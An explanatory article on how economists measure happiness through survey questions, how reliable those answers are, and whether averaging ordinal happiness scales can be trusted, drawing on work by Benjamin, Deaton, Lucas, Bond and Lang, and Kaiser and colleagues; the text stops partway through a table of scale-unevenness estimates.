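# Happiness as an observable quantity: how it is measured, whether it depends on relative income and status, and whether it can serve as an objective

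## What economists mean by happiness data

Happiness data are people's answers to survey questions about how they feel or how they judge their lives. Economists call these reports subjective well-being, or SWB, and have used them for about fifty years to study things that market prices leave out, such as how much unemployment harms a person beyond the lost pay, or whether economic growth has made a population better off. Two recurring disputes in the field depend on exactly which question people are answering. The first is whether reported happiness follows a person's own income or how that income compares with other people's. The second is whether a person or a government could sensibly try to maximise such a measure.

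### The questions

A handful of questions supply most of the data. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a review for economists, collects their wordings from the large surveys. The usual way of sorting these questions comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides subjective well-being (SWB) into life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life or some part of it), affect (feelings at or around a particular time) and eudaimonia (a sense that one's life has meaning and that what one does is worthwhile).

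| Question | Wording | Answers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder, Gallup World Poll | Picture a ladder with "the best possible life for you" at the top and the worst at the bottom. Which step are you on now? | 0 to 10 | Life evaluation |
| Life satisfaction, OECD version | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Life evaluation |
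| Happiness, US General Social Survey | "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days?" | Very happy, pretty happy, not too happy | Closest to life evaluation |
| UK, first of four | "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" | 0 to 10 | Life evaluation |
| UK, second | To what extent are "the things you do in your life" worthwhile? | 0 to 10 | Eudaimonia |
| UK, third | "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" | 0 to 10 | Affect |
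| UK, fourth | "Overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?" | 0 to 10, where 10 is worst | Affect |

The American question is the awkward one because it uses words about feeling but asks people to judge things in general rather than on a particular day.

The different kinds of happiness data are not correlated closely enough for one to substitute for another. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which has asked the public its four questions since 2011, tells analysts not to combine the answers into a single score. Benjamin and colleagues cite a correlation of only about 0.40, across individuals, between life satisfaction and positive feelings. They also cite a study that found women less cheerful and more depressed than men, but also happier and more satisfied with their lives.

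Even two questions of the same kind can give different results. *Are international happiness rankings reliable? (2025)* compares the ladder with life satisfaction in surveys that asked the same people both questions, and finds a correlation of around 0.6 across individuals. Countries still ranked in much the same order on both questions in the Gallup World Poll. But the rankings differed in the Global Flourishing Study, a newer survey of 22 countries, where Egypt came near the top on satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. The paper also finds that estimates of how life circumstances relate to the answers, which are what economists mostly care about, are more robust than the rankings.

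The ladder is best known from the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by it. According to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026), the Gallup poll behind the ranking typically surveys more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries a year. Government statisticians have mostly preferred to measure life satisfaction. When the OECD published its first guidelines in 2013, few member countries collected SWB data in official statistics. According to the annex to the OECD's updated guidelines (2025), 89% of members collected data on life satisfaction by 2023, and 20 of the 27 national well-being programmes in member countries included some SWB measure. More than 80% of members collect life satisfaction data every year.

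The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) also changed the questions the OECD wants every country to ask. There are now three, which take about a minute: life satisfaction, whether the things one does are worthwhile, and average pain over the past seven days. Pain replaced three questions about feeling happy, worried or depressed yesterday. Yesterday may have been an unusual day for any one respondent, so such questions need large samples (at least 2,000 people and ideally 5,000), and no single feeling can represent affect as a whole. The OECD still recommends the older questions to countries with the resources to ask them. A survey with room for only one question should use life satisfaction, so a claim about a nation's "happiness" based on official statistics is usually about life satisfaction.

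Happiness surveys cover many countries, but their response rates can be low. The response rate for the UK questions was 17% in early 2023, and the ONS paused its annual estimates for the year to March 2024 because of problems with response and weighting in its main survey.

### Answer, well-being and utility

"Happiness" can mean the number a respondent gives or how well that person's life is actually going. Economics textbooks also often use it as a loose synonym for utility. Benjamin and colleagues regard shifting between these meanings as a common source of confusion.

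A survey answer, such as a 7, is an observable fact. Well-being is whatever makes a life good for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Hedonists say it is pleasure net of pain. Others say it is the satisfaction of the person's preferences, or a list of goods, such as the freedom to do and be certain things, that count whether or not the person wants them. Utility, in modern economics, is a number that represents preferences. If a person with good information and time to think would pick A over B, then A has the higher utility, but we can't infer from this how either would feel. For example, a mother who works nights to pay for her son's schooling, and would do so again, has higher utility for having taken the job. Her answer to the satisfaction question may well be lower, and whether her life is going better depends on the theory of well-being one holds.

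Utility once had a richer meaning. McFadden (2013), in *The New Science of Pleasure*, traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 described people as seeking pleasure and avoiding pain, and to Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined an instrument, never built, that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. According to McFadden, the early utilitarians assumed utility could be measured but felt little need to measure it. Later economists found they could explain buying and selling without measuring it. If a shopper prefers wine to coffee and coffee to tea, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 predict the same purchases as 1,000, 10 and 1, because only the order matters, and the shopper's choices reveal that order.

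Comparisons between people came under more direct attack. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) challenged a popular argument for redistribution, that moving pounds from rich to poor raises total satisfaction because an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask him or watch what he does. But Robbins argued that asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, because each man may claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood would not measure satisfaction either. Robbins was willing to assume equal capacities for satisfaction as a convenience of democratic life, but he denied that science had shown them to be equal.

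Most economists accepted this view during the 1930s and stopped comparing satisfaction between people because they considered it unscientific. This may not have been progress. Davis reports Robert Cooter and Peter Rappoport's argument that the profession had simply adopted a new research agenda, with a different definition of economics and a narrower idea of what counts as evidence.

The return began with *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974), which drew on thirty surveys from nineteen countries between 1946 and 1970. Some of these surveys used the American three-option question. The World Database of Happiness entry for that series, *Easterlin (1974): study US 1946 /1*, lists the scores as 3 for "very happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 1 for "not too happy". In every survey the highest status group was happier on average than the lowest, yet the link between income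 and happiness was much weaker across countries and over time, a puzzle now named after Easterlin. He treated the answers as a direct measure of human welfare, which Robbins had ruled out. Averages of such answers can be used to compare people's welfare only if well-being is comparable between people and they all use the scale in the same way.

Economists had practical reasons to use survey answers despite the risk. A choice shows what someone expected to like, whereas a survey answer comes after at least some of the consequences have arrived. Often there is no choice to observe, as with a person's country of birth or the death of a parent. But marriage researchers, personality psychologists, mental health epidemiologists and researchers on ageing devised the survey questions between the 1920s and the 1970s for their own purposes. Benjamin and colleagues point out that there is no particular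 reason why these questions should capture what an economist means by utility.

### Utility over what stretch of time?

An economist who does want to read the answers as utility has to say which utility. Flow utility is how well things go for a person, by the standard of their own preferences, in a single period. Write c(t) for everything that matters to them in year t:

flow utility in year t = u(c(t)), or u(t) for short

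Forward-looking utility adds up the flows from now until the last year of life, T, and gives less weight to those further off. The weight comes from a discount factor δ, a number a little below 1, and E means "as the person now expects":

forward-looking utility = E[ u(t) + δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + … + δ^(T−t)·u(T) ]

Lifetime utility includes the past as well:

lifetime utility = E[ δ^(−t)·u(0) + … + δ^(−1)·u(t−1) + u(t) + δ·u(t+1) + … + δ^(T−t)·u(T) ]

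If a life lasts three years, with flow utilities of 4, 6 and 8 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, then flow utility in the middle year is 6. Forward-looking utility in that year also counts the discounted final year, so it is 6 + 0.9 × 8, or 13.2. Lifetime utility adds 4 ÷ 0.9 for the first year, which brings the total to about 17.6. (The past year gets a weight above 1 only because this form of discounting is convenient, and no important conclusion depends on it.) An economist can learn at most about forward-looking utility from people's choices, because today's decisions can't change past years.

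Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan thought answers to the General Social Survey's happiness question best fit forward-looking utility, while David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald thought flow utility was the more natural reading. The choice affects what a finding means. For example, many surveys show that reported happiness is lowest in middle age and higher afterwards. If the answers express flow utility, the years after middle age are better. If they express forward-looking utility, having fewer years left should lower the answers, but good years that were once distant are also closer and so count for more, and the net effect could go either way.

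Researchers can also ask respondents how they interpret the questions. In a study that Benjamin and colleagues describe, people answered an SWB question and then said what period, and whose life, they had been thinking about. Their follow-up answers about the ladder, life satisfaction and general happiness questions matched neither forward-looking nor lifetime utility, and did not much resemble flow utility either. The question about happiness yesterday came closest to flow utility for the respondent alone. Such introspection is fallible evidence, but it suggests that the most popular questions measure something economic theory has no standard term for.

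### The regression, and how it yields a price

Most findings in the field come out of a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights with which a set of circumstances best predicts an outcome. In its basic form:

H = a + b × ln(income) + c × unemployed + d × (other circumstances) + error

H is a person's answer, "unemployed" is 1 for someone out of work and 0 otherwise, and the other circumstances include age, health and marriage. Economists usually enter income as a logarithm (ln) because they assume that H depends on percentage changes in income, so a rise from 20,000 to 40,000 adds as much to H as a rise from 40,000 to 80,000. The coefficient c measures the difference in H between people with and without a job who have the same income, so it excludes lost wages but includes whatever else goes with being out of work.

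The procedure does not guarantee that b is the effect of money. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful, and good health may raise both income and satisfaction. Studies of lottery winners avoid these problems because chance decides who receives the money.

An economist can use these two coefficients to put a price on unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.6 and c is −0.3. Being out of work then lowers the answer by 0.3 points at a given income. To offset that, ln(income) must rise by 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, which means multiplying income by about 1.65. Someone on 30,000 a year would need about 49,500, so the price of unemployment, on top of lost pay, is 19,500. This figure depends heavily on b. If b were 0.3, the same 0.3-point loss would cost about 51,500, so underestimating the effect of income inflates the price of anything else valued this way.

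Whether the 19,500 is due once or every year also depends on the time horizon. Benjamin and colleagues work through a simplified case in which a spell of unemployment lasts one year and hurts only in that year, while differences in income between people are permanent. If H measures flow utility, b reflects one year's income and the price is a single payment of 19,500. If H measures forward-looking utility, b reflects a higher income in every remaining year, and the same data and coefficients give a price of 19,500 a year, or 390,000 over twenty years before discounting.

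They advise against assuming that people would really trade at such prices, partly because people choose the better-paid option more often than they predict it will make them happier. A price worked out from happiness answers is therefore likely to be too high.

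## How people arrive at an answer, and how reliable it is

Any price or effect calculated from happiness data depends on numbers that people come up with in a few seconds. A woman who answers "7" to the Cantril ladder question in a phone survey has to decide what the question means, recall some facts about her life, judge them against a standard and turn that judgement into a number. Errors can enter at every step. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average of a large sample, but errors that push many people's answers in the same direction remain however large the sample is.

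### What the question brings to mind

The ladder question asks about the best possible life "for you" and leaves respondents to decide what that means. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) tested whether the image of a ladder influences what people imagine. They randomly assigned 1,581 UK adults to the original question or to one of four variants. One variant dropped the ladder, and another also dropped the words "top" and "bottom". The other two also had no ladder, and asked about either the happiest or the most harmonious life. Participants then described what the highest point on the scale meant to them.

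When people described the top of the original ladder, 17.3% of their words concerned power or money. That share was 6 percentage points lower in the version without the ladder, and 10.3 points lower in the version that also dropped "top" and "bottom". Answers to the original question also tracked people's view of their own social status more closely (a standardised coefficient of 0.54, against 0.43 without the ladder and 0.31 for the happiness version). Most of the words had nothing to do with power or money, and some may be after-the-fact explanations, since people chose them after answering. But because people were assigned a version at random, the wording must have caused the differences. If a study finds that people of higher rank place themselves higher on the ladder, the ladder image may account for part of that link.

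People also differ in which parts of life, what period and which family members they consider when they answer. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* finds that these interpretations vary between social groups, so a comparison of two groups may in effect compare answers to two different questions. Survey designers can reduce this problem, since small changes in wording moved people towards the intended interpretation.

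### Mood and the previous question

Survey respondents can't review their whole lives before answering. One influential theory holds that they build an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, often using their current mood as a shortcut. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 61 undergraduates wrote about a recent happy or sad event. In the other, interviewers contacted 84 people on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather. People in the happier conditions reported much higher satisfaction with their lives, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters had drawn attention to the cause of their mood, apparently because people discounted a mood once they knew its cause.

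Later work has mostly failed to find effects of that size. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that earlier studies of mood and life satisfaction averaged 11 people per condition. They typically found differences of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, as large as or larger than the usual effect of such exercises on mood itself. That is hard to believe, because writing about a sad event should lower satisfaction only through mood, and so should lower it less than it lowers mood. Yap and colleagues ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Their combined estimate was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the earlier average. If answers on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.3 of a point. Another study, of almost one million Americans, found no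 systematic effect of the weather.

Mood may also have little effect on other self-reports. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports experiments in which inducing a good or bad mood hardly changed what people said about their work, health and personality.

The theory also predicts that earlier questions will change the answer by making some part of life easier to recall. In a 1988 experiment, satisfaction with dating and satisfaction with life were much more strongly correlated when the dating question came first. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi could not reproduce the large difference, and they found only small differences in most of the similar studies they reviewed. They argued that people think about their health or their relationships whatever the interviewer has just mentioned.

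Questions about politics are the main exception. In 2008 the polling company Gallup began asking 1,000 Americans a day the ladder question, right after political questions such as those about the election and the president. In January 2009 it dropped the political questions for a randomly chosen half of the sample. *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton, 2011) found that people who were still asked them placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than those who weren't. Unemployment would lower the national average that much only if three-quarters of the population lost their jobs.

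Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that asking people about the country's direction lowered their ladder answers only if they disapproved of that direction. The political questions also made the elderly look better off relative to the young, so such questions can distort comparisons between groups as well as national averages.

In April 2009 Gallup added a question about the respondent's personal life between the political questions and the ladder question, and the gap fell to less than 0.1 of a rung. But the change meant that later scores could not be compared directly with earlier ones. The national average jumped that day by as much as would normally require national income per head to more than double. In the raw figures, Americans' ladder scores had more than recovered from the financial crisis by the spring of 2009, while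 in Deaton's corrected figures they still had not recovered at the end of 2010. Gallup also revised its 2008 ladder scores slightly upwards.

About sixteen questions after the ladder, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Yet their reports of smiling, enjoyment and happiness the day before did not differ from other people's. Life evaluation may be more prone to this kind of error because it requires a judgement, which thoughts about the state of the country can influence more easily than a report of yesterday's feelings.

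### Finding a standard and a number

The woman on the phone also needs something to judge her life against. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who are badly fed and housed may rate their lives highly because they have learned to expect little. Deaton's country averages are some evidence against this, at least for the ladder. They range from between 3 and 4 in Togo, Benin and Chad to around 8 in Denmark, a gap that would be hard to explain if people judged themselves only against their neighbours or their own low expectations. Reports of happiness yesterday are only weakly related to national income, so Sen's worry is more serious for that measure.

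The error at this step is hard to estimate because there is no correct standard to check against. Researchers also can't assume that everyone wants to be at the top of the scale. When Nilsson and colleagues asked people which level they wanted, fewer than a third of those who saw the original ladder chose 10. Their average preferred level was 8.4, compared with 8.9 when the question did not mention a ladder. A person who moves from 8 to 10 may therefore have passed the level she wanted.

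Then she has to choose a number. Some people use only a few of those on offer. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* looks at people in the Global Flourishing Study who answered both the ladder and the life satisfaction question. In Kenya and Tanzania most answers were 0, 5 or 10. Among Tanzanians who put themselves at 0 on the ladder, the most common satisfaction answer was also 0, but nearly half as many said 10. It is difficult to imagine a state of mind that both answers describe, and the paper suggests that some respondents may have answered almost at random. (Two people may also mean different things by the same 7, which is a separate problem for anyone who averages the answers.)

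### Consistency and outside checks

A reliable question should get the same answer twice from someone whose life has not changed. In a study Lucas describes, people rated their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers had a correlation of only 0.62. Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, let researchers separate lasting differences between people from passing noise. Estimates from these surveys put the reliability of a single life satisfaction question at roughly 0.67 to 0.75.

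A reliability of 0.67 means that two-thirds of the variance in the answers comes from consistent differences between people and one-third is noise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the noise in one person's answer has a standard deviation of about 1.15, so the woman's 7 could easily have been a 6 or an 8. In an average over 1,000 people, the noise shrinks to about 0.04 of a point. Averaging would not shrink Gallup's 0.6-point drop, because the political questions lowered the average answer of the whole group that heard them.

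The same distinction applies to economists' regressions. Random noise in the happiness answers makes the coefficients less precise without biasing them, but errors correlated with income or unemployment do bias them.

People could give the same wrong answer every time, so researchers compare the answers with other evidence. Across many studies, people's ratings of their own well-being correlate at 0.42 on average with ratings by people who know them. That is moderate, but noise in both sets of ratings keeps it well below 1. Low life satisfaction predicts suicidal behaviour, and low job satisfaction predicts leaving a job. Lucas concludes that the measures are generally quite good, and the OECD reports a consensus among researchers that the data are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policy.

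Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, think that economists have been too easily satisfied by such evidence. None of these checks includes anyone's true happiness. They write a person's report as

r(x) = h(x) + b

where x is the person's situation, h is true happiness and b is the error in reporting it. A strong correlation between r and h is compatible with a b that changes with the situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in one situation feel 5.0 on average but understate it by 0.5, while people in another feel 4.8 and understate it by 0.1. Their reports will be 4.5 and 4.7, which puts the two situations in the wrong order.

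To find out whether b does change, Andreoni and colleagues asked people to imagine an event, such as their relationship ending within the next week, and to rate from 1 to 7 how happy they would feel two months later. They also asked what rating people would give if a survey asked them at that point. People who had recently been through the event answered the same two questions about the past. Other versions asked about the death of a loved one, a promotion and, for unemployed people only, getting a dream job. If someone gives two different numbers, we can't believe both her reported happiness and her account of how honestly she reports it.

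On average, people expected to understate their happiness, by a lot after some events and hardly at all after others. This is the opposite of the usual suspicion that people tell interviewers they are happier than they are, although some did expect to exaggerate. In the revised version of the paper, Andreoni and colleagues report that those people also gave higher answers about their current happiness.

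People may not know how they misreport, so the researchers tried the method on an established test of dishonesty, where no one knows whether a given person has lied but the honest distribution of results for the whole group is known. People's accounts of their misreporting matched the actual amount. The happiness results still rely heavily on imagined events. 466 people imagined a breakup, but only 90 had recently been through one, and only 39 had recently been promoted. The size of the error after real events is therefore uncertain, but even a modest error would matter in a study that compares, say, people who have just been promoted with people who have not.

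### People who don't answer

The evidence so far covers only people who answer surveys. Benjamin and colleagues report that the response rate for the Gallup World Poll between 2006 and 2016 was 14% in the median rich country and 69% in the median poorer one. The US General Social Survey reached 51% in 2022. A low response rate does not bias the results if the people who don't answer resemble those who do, but surveys collect little information about the people who don't answer.

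Heffetz and Rabin (2013), in *Conclusions Regarding Cross-Group Differences in Happiness Depend on Difficulty of Reaching Respondents*, studied nonresponse indirectly, using the University of Michigan's records of how many calls it took to get each person to complete its Surveys of Consumers. If people who answer on the eighth call differ from those who answer on the first, people who never answer may differ even more.

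Heffetz and Rabin looked at a yes-or-no question about feeling happy during the past week. In the raw figures, men and women were about equally happy among the people who were easiest to reach, but the harder people were to reach, the happier men were relative to women. After adjustment for other characteristics, women were happier among the easy to reach and men were happier among the hard to reach. Stopping after a few calls could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about which sex was happier than continuing to call.

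One explanation is that busy women are less happy than other women and than busy men. If women have become busier over the decades, that might account for the well-known finding that American women have become less happy. But the problem does not appear in every study. Heffetz and a colleague used call records to re-examine an influential study of life satisfaction in the United States, and found that the details of data collection made no apparent difference to its results. Survey organisations already hold these records, so researchers could run this check much more often than they do.

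### Recording feelings closer to the time

Some researchers prefer experience sampling to asking people to judge their life as a whole. A phone prompts participants at random moments, several times a day, to record what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. Averaging their reported feelings over time gives a measure of affect that hardly depends on memory. The method takes a lot of time and money, and it interrupts participants repeatedly.

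The Day Reconstruction Method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed in 2004, is a less demanding approximation of experience sampling. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or walking the dog, and then record their activity, company and feelings for each. This takes only one session but is still too long for most large surveys, although the American Time Use Survey includes a version of it. Deaton calls the method infeasible in Gallup's daily poll, which instead asks yes-or-no questions about whether people felt a lot of happiness, worry or stress yesterday. Economists have also had less reason to collect such detail because they mostly study income and unemployment, which don't change from hour to hour.

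It isn't clear that the extra effort gives a better measure of how happy someone generally is. Lucas reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 between one reconstructed day and another four weeks later, which is respectable for a single day. But ordinary survey questions agree at least as well as day reconstruction with ratings from people who know the respondent. This comparison may favour ordinary questions if friends, too, judge a life as a whole rather than adding up its moods. Asking the same thing repeatedly may also change the answers. In a personality study, people who rated themselves in several situations reported larger differences between those situations than people who rated themselves in just one. The more detailed methods are most useful for following feelings over hours or days.

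Life evaluations and reports of feelings also measure different things. In Gallup's data, the average ladder score is practically the same every day of the week, whereas feelings are better at weekends. Life evaluation rises only mildly after middle age, while older people report much less stress, worry and anger. The essay *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) gives the example of one person who scores 5 for positive feelings, 5 for negative feelings and 9 for life satisfaction, and another who scores 8, 2 and 6. A hedonist would say that the second person is better off, while someone who accepts people's own verdicts on their lives would say the first, and better measurement can't settle that disagreement.

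### Country rankings

Most of these difficulties affect international rankings. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* compares the Gallup World Poll and the Global Flourishing Study with the World Values Survey, in which people rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. A correlation of 1 between two rankings would mean that countries appear in the same order in both.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
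|---|---|
| Satisfaction and ladder, both from Gallup | 0.92 |
| Ladder from Gallup, ladder from Global Flourishing Study | 0.80 |
| Satisfaction from World Values Survey, ladder from Global Flourishing Study | 0.75 |
| Satisfaction from World Values Survey, satisfaction from Gallup | 0.69 |
| Satisfaction and ladder, both from Global Flourishing Study | 0.59 |
| Satisfaction from World Values Survey, satisfaction from Global Flourishing Study | 0.56 |

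Differences in question wording don't fully explain why the rankings disagree. The World Values Survey's satisfaction ranking is closer to the Global Flourishing Study's ladder ranking than to that study's satisfaction ranking, even though the two satisfaction rankings use the same question. A consistent bias in each survey doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because the ladder and satisfaction rankings agree well within Gallup but poorly within the Global Flourishing Study.

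The order and framing of questions may contribute to the differences between ladder and satisfaction answers. Gallup asked about satisfaction near the end of its interview, long after the ladder question. The Global Flourishing Study asked about it soon after the ladder question and told people to keep picturing the ladder, which should have brought the answers closer together but evidently did not. In Egypt, 14% of respondents answered 5 on the ladder and 10 on satisfaction. No simple explanation fits all the comparisons.

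Gallup's ladder averages are very stable from year to year, but this makes its country ranking look more reliable than it is, because the same country-specific error can recur every year. Small differences in rank therefore deserve little weight, and even large ones need support from another survey.

The relationships between people's circumstances and their answers are more consistent across the two questions. The paper estimated how 15 characteristics, including income, unemployment and marriage, relate to each question in each of 22 countries. Few of the 330 pairs of coefficients clearly disagreed, and the pattern was similar even in Egypt. But agreement doesn't rule out errors that the questions share. If unemployed people understate their happiness whichever question they hear, both coefficients on unemployment will be wrong in the same direction.

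## Whether happiness scores can be averaged and compared

Comparing the average happiness scores of two groups requires three assumptions, even if everyone answers carefully and honestly. The first is that well-being can be compared between people. The second is that people use the scale in the same way, so that two equally happy people give the same number. The third is that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in happiness, so that moving from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as moving from 7 to 8.

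Statistical methods don't overcome Robbins's objection to the first assumption, because they all start from people's own reports. Benjamin and colleagues note that anyone who uses happiness data has to make that assumption. Researchers can at least partly test the other two assumptions. Both are about the reporting function, the rule by which a person turns latent happiness (the unobserved state that an answer is meant to report) into a number.

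### Whether equal steps mean equal differences

A cardinal scale measures the size of differences, as a thermometer does. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner-up may be one second or one hour behind the winner. Averages can mislead if the scale is only ordinal.

Suppose everyone in group A answers 5, while in group B half the people answer 2 and half answer 7. A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. But if the steps get larger towards the top of the scale, so that actual happiness is the square of the answer, A's average is 25 and B's is (4 + 49) ÷ 2 = 26.5, so B is happier on average. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order, so if the answers only rank people's happiness, we have no reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other.

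Half of B is below A by the distance from 2 to 5, and the other half is above A by the distance from 5 to 7, so which group has the higher average depends on which distance is larger. In the original numbers the distances are 3 and 2, and after squaring they are 21 and 24. If the happier half of B had answered 4 instead of 7, no relabelling (a new set of numbers in the same order) could have put B ahead. In general, A's lead survives every relabelling if, wherever we cut the scale, the share of people above the cut is at least as large in A as in B. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

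### Bond and Lang's objection

Dominance shows which group is happier on average only if everyone who gives the same answer is equally happy. That is hard to believe when people can choose from only three answers. Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, treat each answer as covering a range of latent happiness and assume nothing about where people are within that range.

On a three-answer scale, we can then be sure that A is happier on average than B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. The third condition is needed because everyone in A who gives the middle answer might be at the bottom of its range, while everyone in B who gives it might be at the top, almost as happy as people who give the highest answer.

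Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings on subjects such as age, marriage, disability and national income. The data did not meet this condition in any of the nine cases. In the World Values Survey of 2010–14, Malaysia was the only country where nobody chose the lowest of the four answers, and even Malaysia could not be ranked against any other country.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming a shape for latent happiness, most often the normal distribution or bell curve. They can then estimate a mean and a spread for each group. But the ranking of the means holds under every relabelling only if the spreads are exactly equal. To see why, replace latent happiness h with e^(ch), which stretches the top of the scale more strongly the larger c is. If h is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then

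mean of e^(ch) = e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

A larger variance raises this mean because the happiest people count for more. Suppose A has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.0, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4. When c is 1, both groups have a new mean of e^1.5, or about 4.5. At any larger c, B has the higher mean. If the group with the higher original mean also has the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale rather than the top reverses the ranking.

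When Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale until happiness in the average country was as skewed as wealth is in the United States, Nigeria ranked as the happiest country in the World Values Survey. Stretching the bottom equally strongly made it the least happy.

### Kaiser and Vendrik's reply

In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied that many of these reversals require people to use the scale in implausible ways. They also found that a reversal is possible when a circumstance makes people in some parts of the scale happier and people in other parts less happy.

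Their main example comes from Bond and Lang. As national income per head rose in the United States between 1973 and 2006, the share of people who said they were "not too happy" fell, but the share who said they were "very happy" fell about twice as much. If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are scored 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. But it rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

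To see whether steps that unequal are plausible, Kaiser and Vendrik compared the three answers with answers on a 10-point life satisfaction scale in another American survey from 2006. About 12% of people said they were "not too happy", which is close to the share who answered 5 or less on the longer scale. Matching the other answers this way gives the three answers average scores of 4.14, 7.30 and 9.28 on the 10-point scale. The lower step is then 1.6 times the upper one, which is nearly enough for a reversal. Kaiser and Vendrik therefore accept that the sign might be wrong in this case, but they found no relabelling that would turn the fall into a statistically significant rise.

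Reversals are much less plausible on longer scales. If latent happiness were e^h, where h is a person's answer on a 0–10 scale, the step from 9 to 10 would be more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. In German data with about 558,000 answers on a 0–10 scale, no relabelling could reverse the link between unemployment and lower life satisfaction. Relabelling could reverse the link between household income and higher satisfaction only in regressions that left out other circumstances. Even in those regressions, if the steps grew by a constant factor, a reversal would require each step to be at least four times as large as the one below it.

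Bond and Lang's method can reverse these results too, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. Even when an effect looks consistent in the answers, the model can always include a few extremely happy or unhappy people for whom it goes the other way, and stretching the scale far enough gives them enough weight to decide the average. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative, since nobody has observed these people. They concede that we can't tell by introspection whether happiness has a limit, but argue that human biology must impose one in practice.

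They also cite experiments on how people space a scale. Bernard van Praag asked people to assign numbers between 1 and 1,000 to five labels ranging from "very bad" to "very good". The gaps between the labels were about 11%, 27%, 20% and 20% of the range. In a Dutch survey, people reported their happiness on a ten-point scale and with a continuous slider. Measured on the slider, most steps on the ten-point scale were between 0.4 and 1.8 times as large as the step before. So the steps are unequal, but the scale is far from exponential.

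### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, put a number on this unevenness, so that the amount needed to overturn a result can be compared with the amount people actually show. Their measure is

C = standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers ÷ the largest standard deviation those gaps could have

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Squaring the scores on a 0–10 scale turns its ten gaps into 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which have a standard deviation of about 5.7. The standard deviation would be 30 if one gap took up all 100 points, so C is 5.7 ÷ 30, or about 0.19.

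Putting B level with A in the earlier example takes much less than squaring. Kaiser and Lepinteur derive the smallest C that reverses a coefficient, provided that no gap has to shrink below zero:

smallest C = |b| ÷ (R × √(K − 2) × s)

Here b is the original coefficient, R is the range of the scale and K is the number of answers. The scale is cut between each pair of neighbouring answers, and s is the standard deviation, across these cuts, of the difference between the groups in the share of people below the cut. In the example, b is 0.5, R is 10, K is 11 and s is 0.35, so the smallest C is 0.5 ÷ (10 × 3 × 0.35), or about 0.05. The three steps between 2 and 5 only have to be 18% smaller than normal, and the two steps between 5 and 7 only 22% larger. In general, a difference between groups is harder to reverse if it is large, and easier if it varies a lot along the scale.

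Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States in April 2026 to find out what values of C are realistic. After answering a life satisfaction question, people saw a line with a slider for each number from 0 to 10. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed, and the others started in random places. People moved them until the distances matched what they had meant by the numbers. Among the 883 who passed checks of attention and understanding, C averaged 0.17, after a correction for people who hadn't moved the sliders far enough and for those who said they had meant the steps to be equal. Random positions would have given about 0.3.

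The slider task is demanding, so the paper compares its result with those from three other approaches. In the first, a random part of the sample was told to treat the steps as equal, and their answers were compared with everyone else's. In the second, people rated their own height or weight from 0 to 10 and then gave the actual figure. In the third, from a master's thesis by J. Correa Mackliff, people stated the size of every gap between steps.

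| Method | People | Average C |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 883 | 0.17 |
| Instruction to treat steps as equal | 584 | 0.12 |
| Rating one's own height (two surveys) | 976 and 1,147 | 0.14 in both |
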